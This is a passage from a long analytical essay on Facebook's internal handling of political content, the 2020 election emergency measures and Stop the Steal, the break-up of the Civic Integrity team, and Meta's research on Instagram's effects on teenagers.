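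Kaplan has said that he consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers and that no whitelist ever exempted publishers from the misinformation rules, according to The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*. The claim about the whitelist could be literally true, since a company doesn't need a standing whitelist to exempt publishers if its staff can remove strikes one at a time.

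Cunningham also described a 2019 case in which an anti-abortion page called Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. A fact-checking group rated the claim false. After Republican senators complained, Facebook objected to the fact-checkers' ties to advocacy groups and declared the video ineligible for fact-checking, under a draft policy that it apparently never released. The fact-checkers' professional network then investigated and upheld the rating, but it also found that the group should have disclosed those ties, so the senators had a fair complaint about the process.

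Kaplan raised a similar difficulty about Trump in November 2020. He wrote to colleagues that, under existing policy, Trump would become a repeat offender almost as soon as he left office and would lose much of his audience while still leading his party. He thought that both applying the "flawed" programme to Trump and exempting him from it would cause tremendous difficulties.

### The "looting" post

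On 28 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump wrote on Facebook that the military was ready to assume control in Minnesota and that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Facebook's rules banned incitement to violence but allowed discussion of the state's use of force. Kaplan prepared three options for Zuckerberg: remove the post as incitement, leave it up as a statement about state force, or leave it up as a prediction.

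Zuckerberg and Trump then spoke by phone. Wofford reported that Zuckerberg had asked the White House for the call, that Kaplan arranged it and listened in, and that Zuckerberg told Trump he had a problem with his staff. The post stayed up. A little later, Trump posted again, saying that he had spoken "as a fact, not as a statement" and didn't want violence. This second post was consistent with two of Kaplan's options.

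Zuckerberg said publicly that he read the post as a warning about state action and that people needed to know if the government planned to use force. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, compared the post to videos of police violence, which Facebook left up because they were newsworthy. Staff answered that recording violence is different from threatening it. Zuckerberg overruled them at a later meeting, where he repeated Bickert's argument.

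His reading was plausible, and many people would want to see a president's threat even if it broke a website's rules. The way he reached the decision is harder to defend. Before deciding, he spoke to the president who had written the post, and he got his options from the executive responsible for maintaining good relations with the president's party.

Facebook had made a similar exception in December 2015, when Trump posted a video proposing to ban Muslims from entering the United States. Kaplan warned colleagues not to "poke the bear", meaning the Republican Party. Executives left the video up and created the exemption for newsworthy statements that Bickert later used.

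### Cunningham's farewell and the proposed firewall

After the looting post, Kaushik Iyer, an engineering director in Civic Integrity, proposed in a note to colleagues that Facebook split the policy organisation in two. Cunningham's memo quotes a note, almost certainly Iyer's, arguing that policy staff had to pursue two goals at once, applying the company's principles on speech consistently and anticipating how governments would react. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, agreed that content rules and public policy should "live in separate orgs". Rosen later reproached him, saying that senior people at Facebook should not say such things.

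Cunningham proposed a firewall like the one newspapers keep between editors and the business side. The public policy team could still explain decisions to politicians but would not make them. Colleagues pointed out that Twitter already kept the two functions apart. But one thought it contradictory to object to executives' interventions while asking Facebook to take stronger positions on content, and accused Cunningham of neglecting free speech. He replied that an institution could be both opinionated and non-partisan, citing The Economist as an example. Another colleague thought he was probably right on every point but worried that angry governments might ban or break up the company.

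Cunningham had been at Facebook since 2015 and later worked at OpenAI. In his farewell note, also from December 2020, he wrote that Facebook had a "net negative influence on politics in Western countries" and that its leaders were not making a good-faith effort to fix this. He had seen a dozen proposals to measure the objective quality of posts "diluted or killed". Some failed because they would have affected one political side more, typically conservatives, and others because staff could not present them as giving users what they wanted.

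That second obstacle had grown since October 2019, when Zuckerberg gave a speech on free expression at Georgetown University. Cunningham told the committee's staff that employees were afterwards told to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality". Staff could, for example, have measured a publisher's quality by how often other news sites linked to it, but such measures carried political risk.

He thought that the restriction made even successful measures worse. In another post from December 2020, he wrote a team's aim as

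engagement − β × prevalence,

where β is how much engagement the company will give up to reduce the prevalence of harmful content. The efficient approach is to demote each post according to how likely it is to be harmful. Facebook was also reducing the weight of downstream engagement in general, which penalises a harmless post that friends will enjoy along with a false one. For the same loss of engagement, users would therefore see more harmful content. Cunningham suspected that staff chose this method because they could describe it as serving users, when they could not easily get approval for stronger demotions. A colleague disagreed, because Facebook was so bad at detecting misinformation that stronger demotions were not a real option.

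Cunningham has since become more doubtful that social media contributes much to polarisation. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, he judged that it probably does not account for most of the American increase, partly because the trend began 20 years before social media existed. Meta took a similar position in *What the Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy and Daily Life* (2022). His doubt weakens the case that Common Ground would have made a large difference to the country, but has little bearing on his complaint about who made the decisions.

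Facebook declined to say what happened to the proposals to separate the teams. Former staff told the committee that Zuckerberg was happy with Kaplan's role, and Kaplan has since become the company's chief global affairs officer.

### Politics or profit

The committee's staff concluded that Facebook failed to control the activity that contributed to the Capitol attack more because it feared angering Republicans than because of "any profit-seeking pursuit of greater user engagement". Their text is marked as a draft for discussion, and the committee never adopted it. Haugen emphasised profit, but her claim was about the company's general conduct rather than just the events leading up to the attack.

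The cases suggest different motives. Zuckerberg's stated reason in April 2020 was engagement. That can't plausibly explain the strikes removed from a few dozen accounts or the handling of the looting post, since neither could have changed Facebook's total engagement much. Common Ground ran into both concern about engagement and fear of politicians. That fear may also be partly a concern about profit, because Congress and the Justice Department were investigating Facebook in those years, and a hostile government could have cost it far more than a small drop in engagement. The distinction between the two motives still matters for choosing a remedy, because a firewall might have protected the fact-checking programme but would not have helped a proposal that reduced comments and reshares.

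Some of this caution is defensible. An unelected private company that decides what billions of people see should worry if its rules mostly affect one political side. Fishman told the committee that politicians had left companies to set the limits of political speech, though the companies lacked the legitimacy to do so.

Cunningham complained that the public policy team preferred "fairness in outcome" to "fairness in decision-making". Suppose that fact-checkers penalise 50 conservative posts and 20 liberal ones. Fairness in outcome treats that gap as a fault in itself. But conservatives may have posted 100 false stories and liberals 40, with the checkers catching half of each. The rule would then be even-handed, and equalising the totals would mean excusing 30 false stories because of who posted them. The same totals could also arise if each side posted 70 false stories and the checkers examined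 conservatives' posts more closely. Facebook could have told these situations apart only by having people without a stake in the answer check a sample of posts from both sides, including posts that nobody had penalised.

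## The 2020 election measures and the end of the Civic Integrity team

In the autumn of 2020, integrity staff got much of what they asked for because Facebook's executives feared what might happen on the platform around the US election. The executives approved restrictions they had refused at other times. Within weeks of the vote, the company broke up the team that had prepared these restrictions and dropped many of them, though it kept a few permanently.

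Civic Integrity developed 63 *break-glass measures*, temporary restrictions for emergencies. Haugen told the House January 6th Committee that they were like a car's brake, which can slow the car slightly or stop it. Most of what outsiders know about the measures comes from the committee staff's draft report, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*. The staff had a list of the measures with their dates, but the draft gives conflicting dates for some of them, usually only a few days apart.

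### How staff won the argument

In August 2020, Guy Rosen, Samidh Chakrabarti and Tom Alison, a vice president of engineering, received a warning that harmful civic groups were growing faster than Facebook's systems could handle. Civic groups were those with a lot of political content. About 70 of the 100 most-viewed civic groups already had such bad records that Facebook would not recommend them to users.

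Rosen took this seriously. Facebook set up a task force and built a tool that picked out risky groups for human reviewers. By December, the reviewers had removed 400 groups with more than a billion combined views. Rosen also wrote to the policy side about slowing the growth of new groups. He called the problem "the usual growth vs. integrity tension" and added that Alison strongly supported the idea.

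Andy O'Connell, who ran product policy, was sceptical. He pointed out that much of the worrying content broke no written rule. He also recalled an earlier case where 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups that spread vaccine misinformation. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting how many invitations those users could send.

On 2 September, a data scientist warned Rosen more bluntly that Facebook could not catch even a small fraction of the hate, violence and misinformation on its platform, and that it was breaking its recent promises about recommendations. The data scientist proposed pausing *all* recommendations of groups until after the election and drastically limiting the growth of new groups.

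Facebook did not go that far, but it took many of these steps over the next six weeks or so. It stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because its software could not yet judge them, and then stopped recommending any civic group in the United States. It also limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. Sandberg had refused this kind of limit. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, publicly called for a pause on group recommendations at about the same time, but Facebook was already planning one. Employees discussed how to go ahead without seeming to give in to outside pressure.

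Zuckerberg also changed his mind, at least for the emergency. From late October Facebook ran demotion by probability at the full strength he had refused in April. He held back another measure, which would have demoted news publishers with low scores for "News Ecosystem Quality", Facebook's internal rating of their trustworthiness, because he worried about changing which news sources people saw just before they voted. That was a respectable reason, and Facebook launched the measure on 7 November, after the election. By then, low-rated publishers were responsible for up to 70 per cent of the content from Facebook pages that attacked the legitimacy of the result.

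The table gives the dates of six measures.

| Measure | Launched | First ended | After 6 January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | Relaunched, then ended again |
| Demotion in proportion to the probability of hate speech or incitement | 20 to 29 October, in steps | 3 December | Relaunched, then ended in late January |
| Demotion of posts containing phrases about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Relaunched for two other false claims, then ended on 30 January |
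| Demotion of low-rated news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | Relaunched on 13 January, ended on 16 February |
| No recommendations of civic groups | 20 October | Never | Made permanent |
| No recommendations of groups under 21 days old | By 4 October | Never | Made permanent |

The promise that the measures were temporary probably helped staff get them approved. An executive who would not accept a permanent loss of engagement might accept one for six weeks. But staff who get a measure approved as temporary have already agreed that it should end, so they can only argue about when.

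### Stop the Steal

Facebook had mainly feared a repeat of 2016, when Russian operators used the platform to interfere in the election. That did not happen, and employees felt triumphant and relieved. But NPR (2021) reported that a dangerous movement was already growing on the platform.

On 4 November, the day after the vote, right-wing activists created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which claimed that Democrats were stealing the election from Trump. Facebook removed it after 22 hours and 23 minutes, when it had 361,292 members. The company regarded false claims that an election was stolen as political opinion and had no rule against them. It instead removed the group because members were calling for violence, in what it called a "spirit of the policy" decision.

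Copies of the group soon appeared. By the end of November there had been 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them, or 13 per cent. Without a rule about the claim itself, staff had to wait for each group to collect enough strikes for other offences, such as hate speech. Facebook had lowered the number of strikes needed to remove a group from five to three before the election, but a data scientist pointed out that the software caught so little that a group with three strikes might have committed 300 violations. Members also seldom reported each other's posts, perhaps because they agreed with them.

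Just 0.3 per cent of members sent 30 per cent of the invitations, on average about 140 times as many each as an ordinary member. These members were in frequent contact with each other. Some ran several accounts, which Facebook's rules forbid, and organisers set up backup groups before the company removed the originals. An internal post-mortem from March 2021, revealed by BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, found that Facebook had failed to act properly against the movement. According to the post-mortem, as quoted by Fortune (2021), an early focus on individual violations had made the company "miss the harm in the broader network".

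Most of the break-glass measures were still running in November, so their end does not explain all this. The limit on invitations was in force when the first group appeared. It stopped 400 people from sending more invitations on 4 November and 250 the next day. At 100 invitations each, the 400 could have sent 40,000 that day, compared with as many as 900,000 under the old limit. The limit may well have slowed the group down, but the group still gained more than 360,000 members in under a day. A radio report carried by GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, cited the attempt to slow civic groups as an example of a measure that did not work very well.

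In November, Facebook had no rule that let staff act against the movement as a whole. Slowing groups down could give staff more time to decide, but that was of limited use if nobody was willing to make a decision.

### The study that Rosen refused

Chakrabarti tried to prompt such a decision after the election by proposing a working group to study the "torrent" of content that denied the result. He thought this content could prove as serious a problem for Facebook as Russian interference had been in 2016. By his account, Rosen replied that even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action" that Rosen did not support.

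Rosen overruled him, if Chakrabarti's account is right. Chakrabarti was not a neutral source, since he gave the account in critical feedback about Rosen that he sent to human resources in January 2021, after he had lost his team. The House January 6th Committee's staff treated Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, as confirming that no study followed. But in the interview transcript, Fishman said he was sure somebody had looked into Stop the Steal, though he couldn't remember any particular study.

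Staff were already counting views of the most popular false claims about the election, which totaled tens of millions. They had no rule to enforce and kept the count for "situational awareness". Executives therefore did not need a working group to tell them that the claims were widespread. A working group could have explained how the movement was recruiting, and would probably have recommended something. Somebody senior would then have had to accept the recommendation or reject it on the record. If Rosen said what Chakrabarti attributed to him, Rosen wanted to avoid that choice.

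Fishman was also overruled when he argued in November and December for removing more of the Stop the Steal groups. He wanted them removed because their membership overlapped with that of militias and they contained a lot of hate speech and incitement. Other senior people preferred to act only on individual violations. He could not remember who had taken which side, and he thought the decision was hard.

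That summer Facebook had created a category called "violence-inducing conspiracy networks", which allowed it to remove QAnon groups without waiting for each to break another rule. The committee's staff thought Facebook could have put Stop the Steal in this category. Fishman disagreed, because the category required a record of violence tied directly to the conspiracy theory, and in his view Stop the Steal had no such record until 6 January.

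### The break-up of Civic Integrity

On 2 December Rosen announced that Facebook would divide Civic Integrity's work among separate teams. One would handle long-term responses to fake accounts and other harms, another would build tools, and a third would monitor problems as they arose and try to limit them. These look much like Civic Integrity's existing three pillars, which suggests that much of the work continued under new managers.

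Facebook said it had integrated the team rather than disbanded it. It told the committee's staff that it wanted to make its integrity work more efficient and spread Civic Integrity's lessons through the rest of the organisation. Fortune reported that Facebook had disbanded the team and dispersed its experts as the campaign against the election result intensified. Both accounts could be accurate. Most of the team's members still worked on integrity, but Facebook no longer had one large team whose leader was responsible for elections and could argue for them against the rest of the company.

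The timing was probably not as bad as it looks, because Chakrabarti and other leaders had been commenting on reorganisation proposals since the summer. Facebook therefore did not break up the team in response to anything the team did after the election. But after months of planning, Facebook could presumably have waited until the new president took office.

Part of the motive was that other teams disliked working with Civic Integrity. In an email to John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, Rosen said he hoped to fix the "rocky relationship" between Hegeman's team and Civic Integrity. Fishman had heard that Civic Integrity wanted bigger changes to the recommendation systems and did not always consult the people who ran them. He suggested that the team had less incentive to cooperate because it had its own engineers and could build things without persuading another team to help. He stressed that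 this was effectively hearsay and that he had no strong view about the reorganisation.

The complaint may have been fair. But a team that exists partly to make other teams accept slower growth will annoy them even if it consults them constantly, so its reputation for being difficult is poor evidence about whether it behaved badly.

Rosen had also raised the matter in one of Chakrabarti's twice-yearly performance reviews. To "meet expectations", Chakrabarti needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams. Chakrabarti saw this as a thinly veiled attempt to stop him from dissenting, and said Rosen had used the same tactic on others. He also complained that Rosen had told the team to focus on carrying out policies instead of trying to influence them.

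"Zero" drama is an odd standard for the head of an integrity team, because drama depends partly on how other teams react. A manager can reasonably ask someone to get on with colleagues, but under this condition Chakrabarti would have failed if a product manager reacted angrily to a proposal that would slow growth, however politely he made it. The safest way to meet the condition would have been to propose only what other teams already liked.

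Chakrabarti went on leave at around the time of the reorganisation, according to press reports, and left the company in the autumn of 2021.

### The rollback in December

Facebook's metrics for violent incitement rose sharply just after the vote, by up to 45 per cent by some counts, but had returned to pre-election levels by the start of December. The company then set 8 December as the target date for ending the emergency and rolled back at least 34 of the 63 measures, some of them a few days early. Staff debated the merits of each measure, and the company extended several that dealt with incitement, especially in comments.

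On 8 December an employee noted that Facebook had also switched off three measures too early by accident. One had stopped groups from adding phrases that denied the election result to their names, and the other two had restricted comments in groups where many comments were hateful or violent. Facebook chose not to turn them back on. The recorded reasons were that they were "not likely to be obvious" and that restoring them wasn't "worth the risk".

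A few days earlier, Facebook's leaders had discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections until Georgia's Senate runoff elections on 5 January. They thought the measures were for national events that might overwhelm the company's normal processes, and that an election in one state did not qualify.

Fishman disagreed with the rollback but defended the people who decided on it. He said they had real data and that the measures had demoted harmless posts by mistake, though he would have accepted those mistakes until the inauguration on 20 January. He mainly criticised the company for looking only at activity on Facebook. His own team also followed sites such as Parler, Telegram and TheDonald.win, where some of the people who worried him most were active. He recalled that everyone at Facebook was terrified before the election, but only his team still was afterwards.

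Facebook's rollback is partly excusable because nobody deciding on it could have known that 6 January would matter. On 7 December, the company's security team judged that the protests were "losing momentum". Facebook removed the limit on invitations on 16 December, three days before Trump called his supporters to Washington for 6 January.

The excuse doesn't explain everything, though. Facebook officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that they had foreseen possible violence after the election and always expected the challenges to last until the inauguration. If so, it is hard to see why they ended so many measures more than a month early. Fortune reported that some measures, including the election war room, stayed in place until after the inauguration. But there is no sign that Facebook reconsidered the others after Trump's call on 19 December.

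### 6 January and the relaunch

Fishman became much more alarmed around New Year, when he saw people on other sites writing more specifically about the Capitol. Facebook's crisis centre had planned to be on high alert for the Georgia runoffs on 5 January and then stand down. He got it to stay on high alert for another day, which mainly meant having more people on call.

After the mob broke into the Capitol, staff started turning the election measures back on. Just Security's *How Facebook is Misleading the Public About Its Role in January 6* describes an internal document that lists "Levers, Previously Rolled Back", including stronger demotions and limits on invitations to worrying groups. Facebook then went further than it had in November. On 8 January it blocked searches for Stop the Steal groups, and on 11 January it began removing content containing the phrase. It also stopped 8,500 users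 it considered risky from creating groups, events or live videos.

Many employees were angry. One complained that ordinary staff had found ways to improve the platform but had been "actively held back". Another complained that managers shut down many ideas backed by research.

Executives publicly denied that Facebook was to blame. Sandberg said people had largely organised the events on other platforms. Nick Clegg, the vice president for global affairs, called it "ludicrous" to explain the attack by social media. Just Security replied that few people were making the argument he rejected. One can hold Trump and the rioters responsible and still ask whether Facebook made things worse.

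### Whether the measures could have prevented the attack

Fishman did not think any step by Facebook, including those he had argued for, could have prevented the violence. The belief that Democrats had stolen the election came from the president, cable television and most of the conservative media. To get rid of it, Facebook would have had to remove much of the American conservative movement from its platform, and he thought this might have made people angrier. The Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, two far-right organisations whose members took part in the attack, did most of their planning elsewhere. He still thought Facebook should have removed more groups, because a company ought to stop people from abusing its tools even when this won't change the outcome.

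He had some interest in this conclusion, since preventing organised violence was his team's job. But he was willing to criticise Facebook, and his argument fits what happened in November, when the movement grew very quickly with most of the measures in place. Still, he claimed that nothing could have worked, which nobody can know. A smaller crowd might have failed to get past the police, and it is unclear how many fewer people would have come if Facebook had removed 300 groups in November.

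To find more direct evidence, the committee's staff examined the Facebook activity of over 300 people charged over the attack, and found more than 1,700 groups that contained at least one of them. Most of the defendants read political disinformation but did not write it. At least three times as many believed in QAnon as court documents had suggested. These findings show that many rioters spent time in extreme groups, but not that the groups made them riot, because the draft doesn't compare them with similar Trump supporters who stayed at home, some of whom may have belonged to just as many extreme groups.

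The documents also show more about what happened than about why. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette noted that they do not fully explain how Facebook made its decisions. In some, the company appears unable to keep up with the speed and scale of its network, and in others it appears worried about engagement or its reputation. The committee's staff conceded that no one will ever know what political conversation on Facebook would have looked like if the measures had stayed in place.

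### What Facebook kept

In February 2021, a few weeks after the attack, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all break-glass measures that affected groups. An internal assessment had found that limiting invitations reduced confirmed invitations by 16 to 29 per cent, the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 per cent, and the number of groups active each day by 1 to 2 per cent. Joins presumably fell by less than invitations because people can also find groups through searches, links and friends.

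The assessment found no statistically significant effect on the later measures that its authors cared most about. The quoted passage does not make clear what these were. If they were measures of harm, the growth team had a reasonable case, because the limit had a definite downside and no proven benefit. If they were measures of how much people used Facebook overall, the limit had a smaller downside than the other figures suggest.

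Even on the reading that favours the growth team, averages are a bad way to judge this kind of measure. Suppose that there are 100,000 groups and 20 of them are dangerous. A limit on invitations leaves ordinary groups with a few fewer members each, and with so many groups the loss is easy to measure. The benefit comes from slowing 20 groups, which will hardly change an average across 100,000, even if one of them is the next Stop the Steal. The assessment seems to allow for this. It cites "anecdotal evidence" that the limit slowed harmful groups, and gives the 650 cases in which it restrained people inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group.

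Facebook decided to use the limit only in emergencies, but the growth team did not get everything it wanted. Around March 2021, the company made permanent its bans on recommending civic groups and groups less than 21 days old. Both bans were still in force when the committee's staff wrote their draft in 2022.

Those two bans are the best evidence from Facebook that integrity staff could succeed from inside the company. Staff had identified the problem, proposed the remedy and got it running before the election, and it stayed in place even after the growth team directly asked for its removal. The attack surely helped, since it would have been embarrassing to start recommending political groups again so soon after it. But staff already had a working measure in place when the company's leaders became willing to keep it.

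They also had unusually good figures. Groups that Facebook later removed for breaking its rules made up 14.6 per cent of the civic group recommendations it showed users, compared with 0.8 per cent of recommendations for other groups. The ban's drawback was that about 85 per cent of the civic recommendations it stopped were for groups that Facebook never removed. But those groups could carry on as before, and people could still search for them or accept an invitation.

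Facebook also kept two narrower measures. It continued to demote videos about politics from low-rated news pages, and it made the demotion of probable hate speech permanent. The emergency threshold for demoting hate speech had been 50 per cent certainty instead of 70. Facebook stopped demoting low-rated publishers across the whole feed and stopped demoting every post in proportion to its risk. It also dropped a "circuit breaker" that slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites, although Hegeman had wanted to make it permanent.

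The main feature the surviving measures share is their narrow scope. Each applied to a limited category of groups or posts, so it reduced total activity on Facebook only slightly. It is less clear that political sensitivity determined which measures survived, because the surviving measure on news videos relied on the same publisher ratings as one that Facebook dropped. This pattern is based on the dozen or so measures, out of 63, whose fate the committee's staff described in detail.

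Fishman doubted that these narrow measures were valuable, at least against groups like Stop the Steal. He called the claim that such groups grew through recommendations "garbage", because he saw people inviting each other. But Facebook had already stopped recommending civic groups by then, so invitations were bound to account for more of the growth. Before any such ban, the company's own research had found that most joins to extremist groups came from its recommendations, so the ban probably did some good. But after February 2021, the organisers of such a group could again invite people in bulk until Facebook declared another emergency.

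## Instagram's research on teenagers and what became of such research

Researchers at Instagram, the photo-sharing app that Facebook bought in 2012, wanted to know whether the app made teenagers feel worse. This was harder to measure than the invitations, reshares and groups that the Civic Integrity team could count. The Instagram researchers' slides became some of the best-known documents in Haugen's collection, and lawyers have since obtained many more on how executives treated this kind of research.

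*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that staff gave five presentations on teenagers' mental health in the 18 months to the spring of 2021. The subject mattered to the business because about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, compared with 5 million on Facebook, and more than 40 per cent of Instagram's users were 22 or younger.

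### One in three teenage girls

The headline of one slide was "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It came from a survey of Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries, which staff shared inside the company in November 2019. Each person got six yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced particular problems, such as loneliness or poor sleep, in the past 30 days. The problems were chosen at random from a list of "hard life moments" and did not have to involve Instagram. People who answered yes at least once then got a follow-up question about whether Instagram had made one of their problems better, made it worse or had no effect.

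The sample shrank at each step, and fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the questions about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that the company published with its own critical notes. "One in three" therefore means about 50 girls at most.

Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, defended the company publicly in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She pointed out that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported a body-image problem. If 400 of 1,000 girls had such a problem, for example, about 130 of the 1,000, or roughly one in eight, would feel that Instagram made it worse. She complained that the Journal had not made this explicit, although its article did describe the slide as being about girls "who experience the issues".

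Raychoudhury also published answers missing from the headline. For teenage girls who reported a problem, the table shows how they thought Instagram had affected it. In the rows for body image and suicidal thoughts, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

| Problem | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
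| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Body image was the only one of 12 problems for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Fewer than 150 girls answered that question, so even that gap could plausibly be due to chance. But the results the company liked also rest on few answers. Fewer than 200 people across all ages answered the follow-up about suicide and self-harm, so the encouraging 38 per cent comes from a very small group of girls. Helping 38 per cent of girls with suicidal thoughts also does not cancel out making those thoughts worse for 13 per cent.

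### Forty teenagers and an online survey

Another set of slides, "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", dates from October 2019. For this research, Instagram held two-hour focus groups with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles and surveyed 1,221 American and 1,282 British users online. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022), a review by outside academics, found that the slides left out much of the method. For instance, some charts merged the answers to two questions without explaining how.

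According to one slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". Facebook later noted that it had recruited the 40 teenagers because of their negative experiences. It also noted that the discussion guide asked how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so the answers to that question are hard to call unprompted.

The Journal wrote that, among surveyed teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of Americans traced them to Instagram. According to Facebook's notes, the calculation excluded everyone who had experienced problems but said none of those problems began on Instagram, and this exclusion alone roughly doubled the percentages. Of the roughly 2,500 teenagers in the whole survey, 16 traced suicidal thoughts to the app. The company called this about 1 per cent, though it is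 closer to 0.6 per cent.

That correction is fair, but 0.6 per cent of the 22 million American teenagers who used Instagram each day would still be about 130,000 people. The survey did not use a random sample, so this is not a reliable estimate of how many had the same experience, but it shows why researchers would take 16 answers seriously.

### What the studies could show about cause

Neither 2019 study could establish causation. Both relied on teenagers to guess how they would have felt without Instagram, which is difficult for anyone. Teenagers who were unhappy with their lives also gave more negative answers about other influences on them, so some may have blamed Instagram for a mood that had other causes.

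Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies teenagers and technology, has another objection, which Feifer relays: adults and the press keep telling teenagers that social media is bad for them. In a 2020 study, most of the teenagers her team asked agreed, but she found little or no connection between their social media use and objective measures of their health.

General unhappiness doesn't easily explain why body image came out so much worse than sadness or loneliness in the same survey. Something about Instagram, with its stream of photographs of attractive people, may well have been responsible. Teenagers may also have heard more about Instagram's effect on body image than on loneliness, which could have influenced their answers. In 2021 the researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to records of what each person had seen. These larger surveys largely avoid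 the problem of small samples, but they can't settle the question of cause either, because unhappy people may seek out different posts.

In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which they asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, describes the study based on a filing by American school districts that are suing Meta. The people who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). According to the filing, Meta then ended the work and declared that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the result. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet about the findings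 would resemble the tobacco companies' behaviour.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the method was flawed. In a fuller statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said that Mercury was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects and had failed to do so. This is a reasonable scientific objection. People who give up Facebook know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Still, a failed pilot is normally a reason to design a better study, and Meta could afford one. Mercury also tested Facebook, so even a sound result would be weak evidence about Instagram's effects on girls.

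### Hidden likes, filters and celebrities

In January 2021, Instagram's researchers wrote that sharing or viewing filtered selfies made people feel worse, and staff suggested promoting "fun" filters over beautifying ones. In March the researchers suggested showing users fewer celebrity posts about fashion, beauty and relationships, and more posts from close friends. An employee asked whether celebrities' perfect lives weren't the reason teenagers came to Instagram. A former executive said people used the app because it was a competition, and that this was the fun part.

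Judging by these replies, the problem was harder than the one Civic Integrity faced with group invitations, because Facebook could limit invitations and still have groups, whereas Instagram would be a different product without attractive strangers. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," one former researcher told Wells and colleagues.

Executives did adopt one idea, which was to hide the number of "likes" on photos. Teenagers in focus groups had said that the counts made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding them in a trial called Project Daisy. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall measures of well-being. Senior executives still argued for launching the feature, because the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021 Facebook and Instagram made hidden counts an option, and Adam Mosseri,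 the head of Instagram, publicly admitted that the feature did not much change how people felt.

The company launched Daisy, a harmless enough change that gave people a choice about like counts, though it had no measured benefit to well-being. Yet Zuckerberg had refused to extend a change in how Facebook used downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions), even though that change had worked in tests.

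Zuckerberg also resisted limits on cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. In a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury, he said he cared about letting people express themselves and had seen only anecdotes, with no clear evidence of harm (Fortune, 2026). Anecdotes are weak evidence, but a company that demands clear evidence before it acts has a particular duty to fund the studies that might produce it.

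### Béjar's survey

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user-safety tools until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg and other senior executives about a survey of unwanted experiences. About half of the Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances in that time. Béjar wrote that only 1 per cent of people with a bad experience reported it to Instagram, and that Instagram removed the content in 2 per cent of the reported cases.

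Béjar wanted the company to set goals based on what users experienced, and to give teenagers an easy way to flag an unwanted advance. He has said that Zuckerberg never replied, and it is debatable whether a lack of reply counts as overruling him.

Béjar has since testified that internal data put harm to teenagers at 400 times the rate Meta gave the public, as Myle recounts in *Zuckerberg Knew. A Whistleblower Has the Emails to Prove It*. Different units could produce that ratio even if Meta did not lie. Meta's prevalence figures count views, while Béjar's survey counted people who had unwanted experiences over a week. Suppose that 5 views in every 10,000 are of bullying, spread evenly among users. Someone who sees 1,000 posts in a week then has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one bullying post, which is nearly 800 times the rate per view. Many unwanted experiences also break no rule,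 so even an accurate measure of violations would miss them.

Both measures could therefore be correct, but Meta's use of the smaller one in its public reports was misleading to parents, who presumably want to know how likely their child is to have a bad week.

### Research after the leak

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Journal's article on Instagram, Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that recent events had made him consider whether "we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in early 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* reprints The Verge's account. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought Meta deserved praise for its research but expected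 the press to use any finding to claim the company wasn't doing enough. Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, describe him as asking whether to stop the mental health research, which is stronger than the email's wording.

His executives did not want to stop. Javier Olivan replied that trying to understand the issues was "the responsible thing to do", though he suggested limiting the work to areas where there was a clear correlation between a problem and Meta's products. The company would often need research to identify those areas. A few days later Guy Rosen set out several options. The most extreme was to disband the teams that studied sensitive topics and hire outsiders when needed. The executives chose a milder option, which was to bring those teams together so that the company could better control access to their work.

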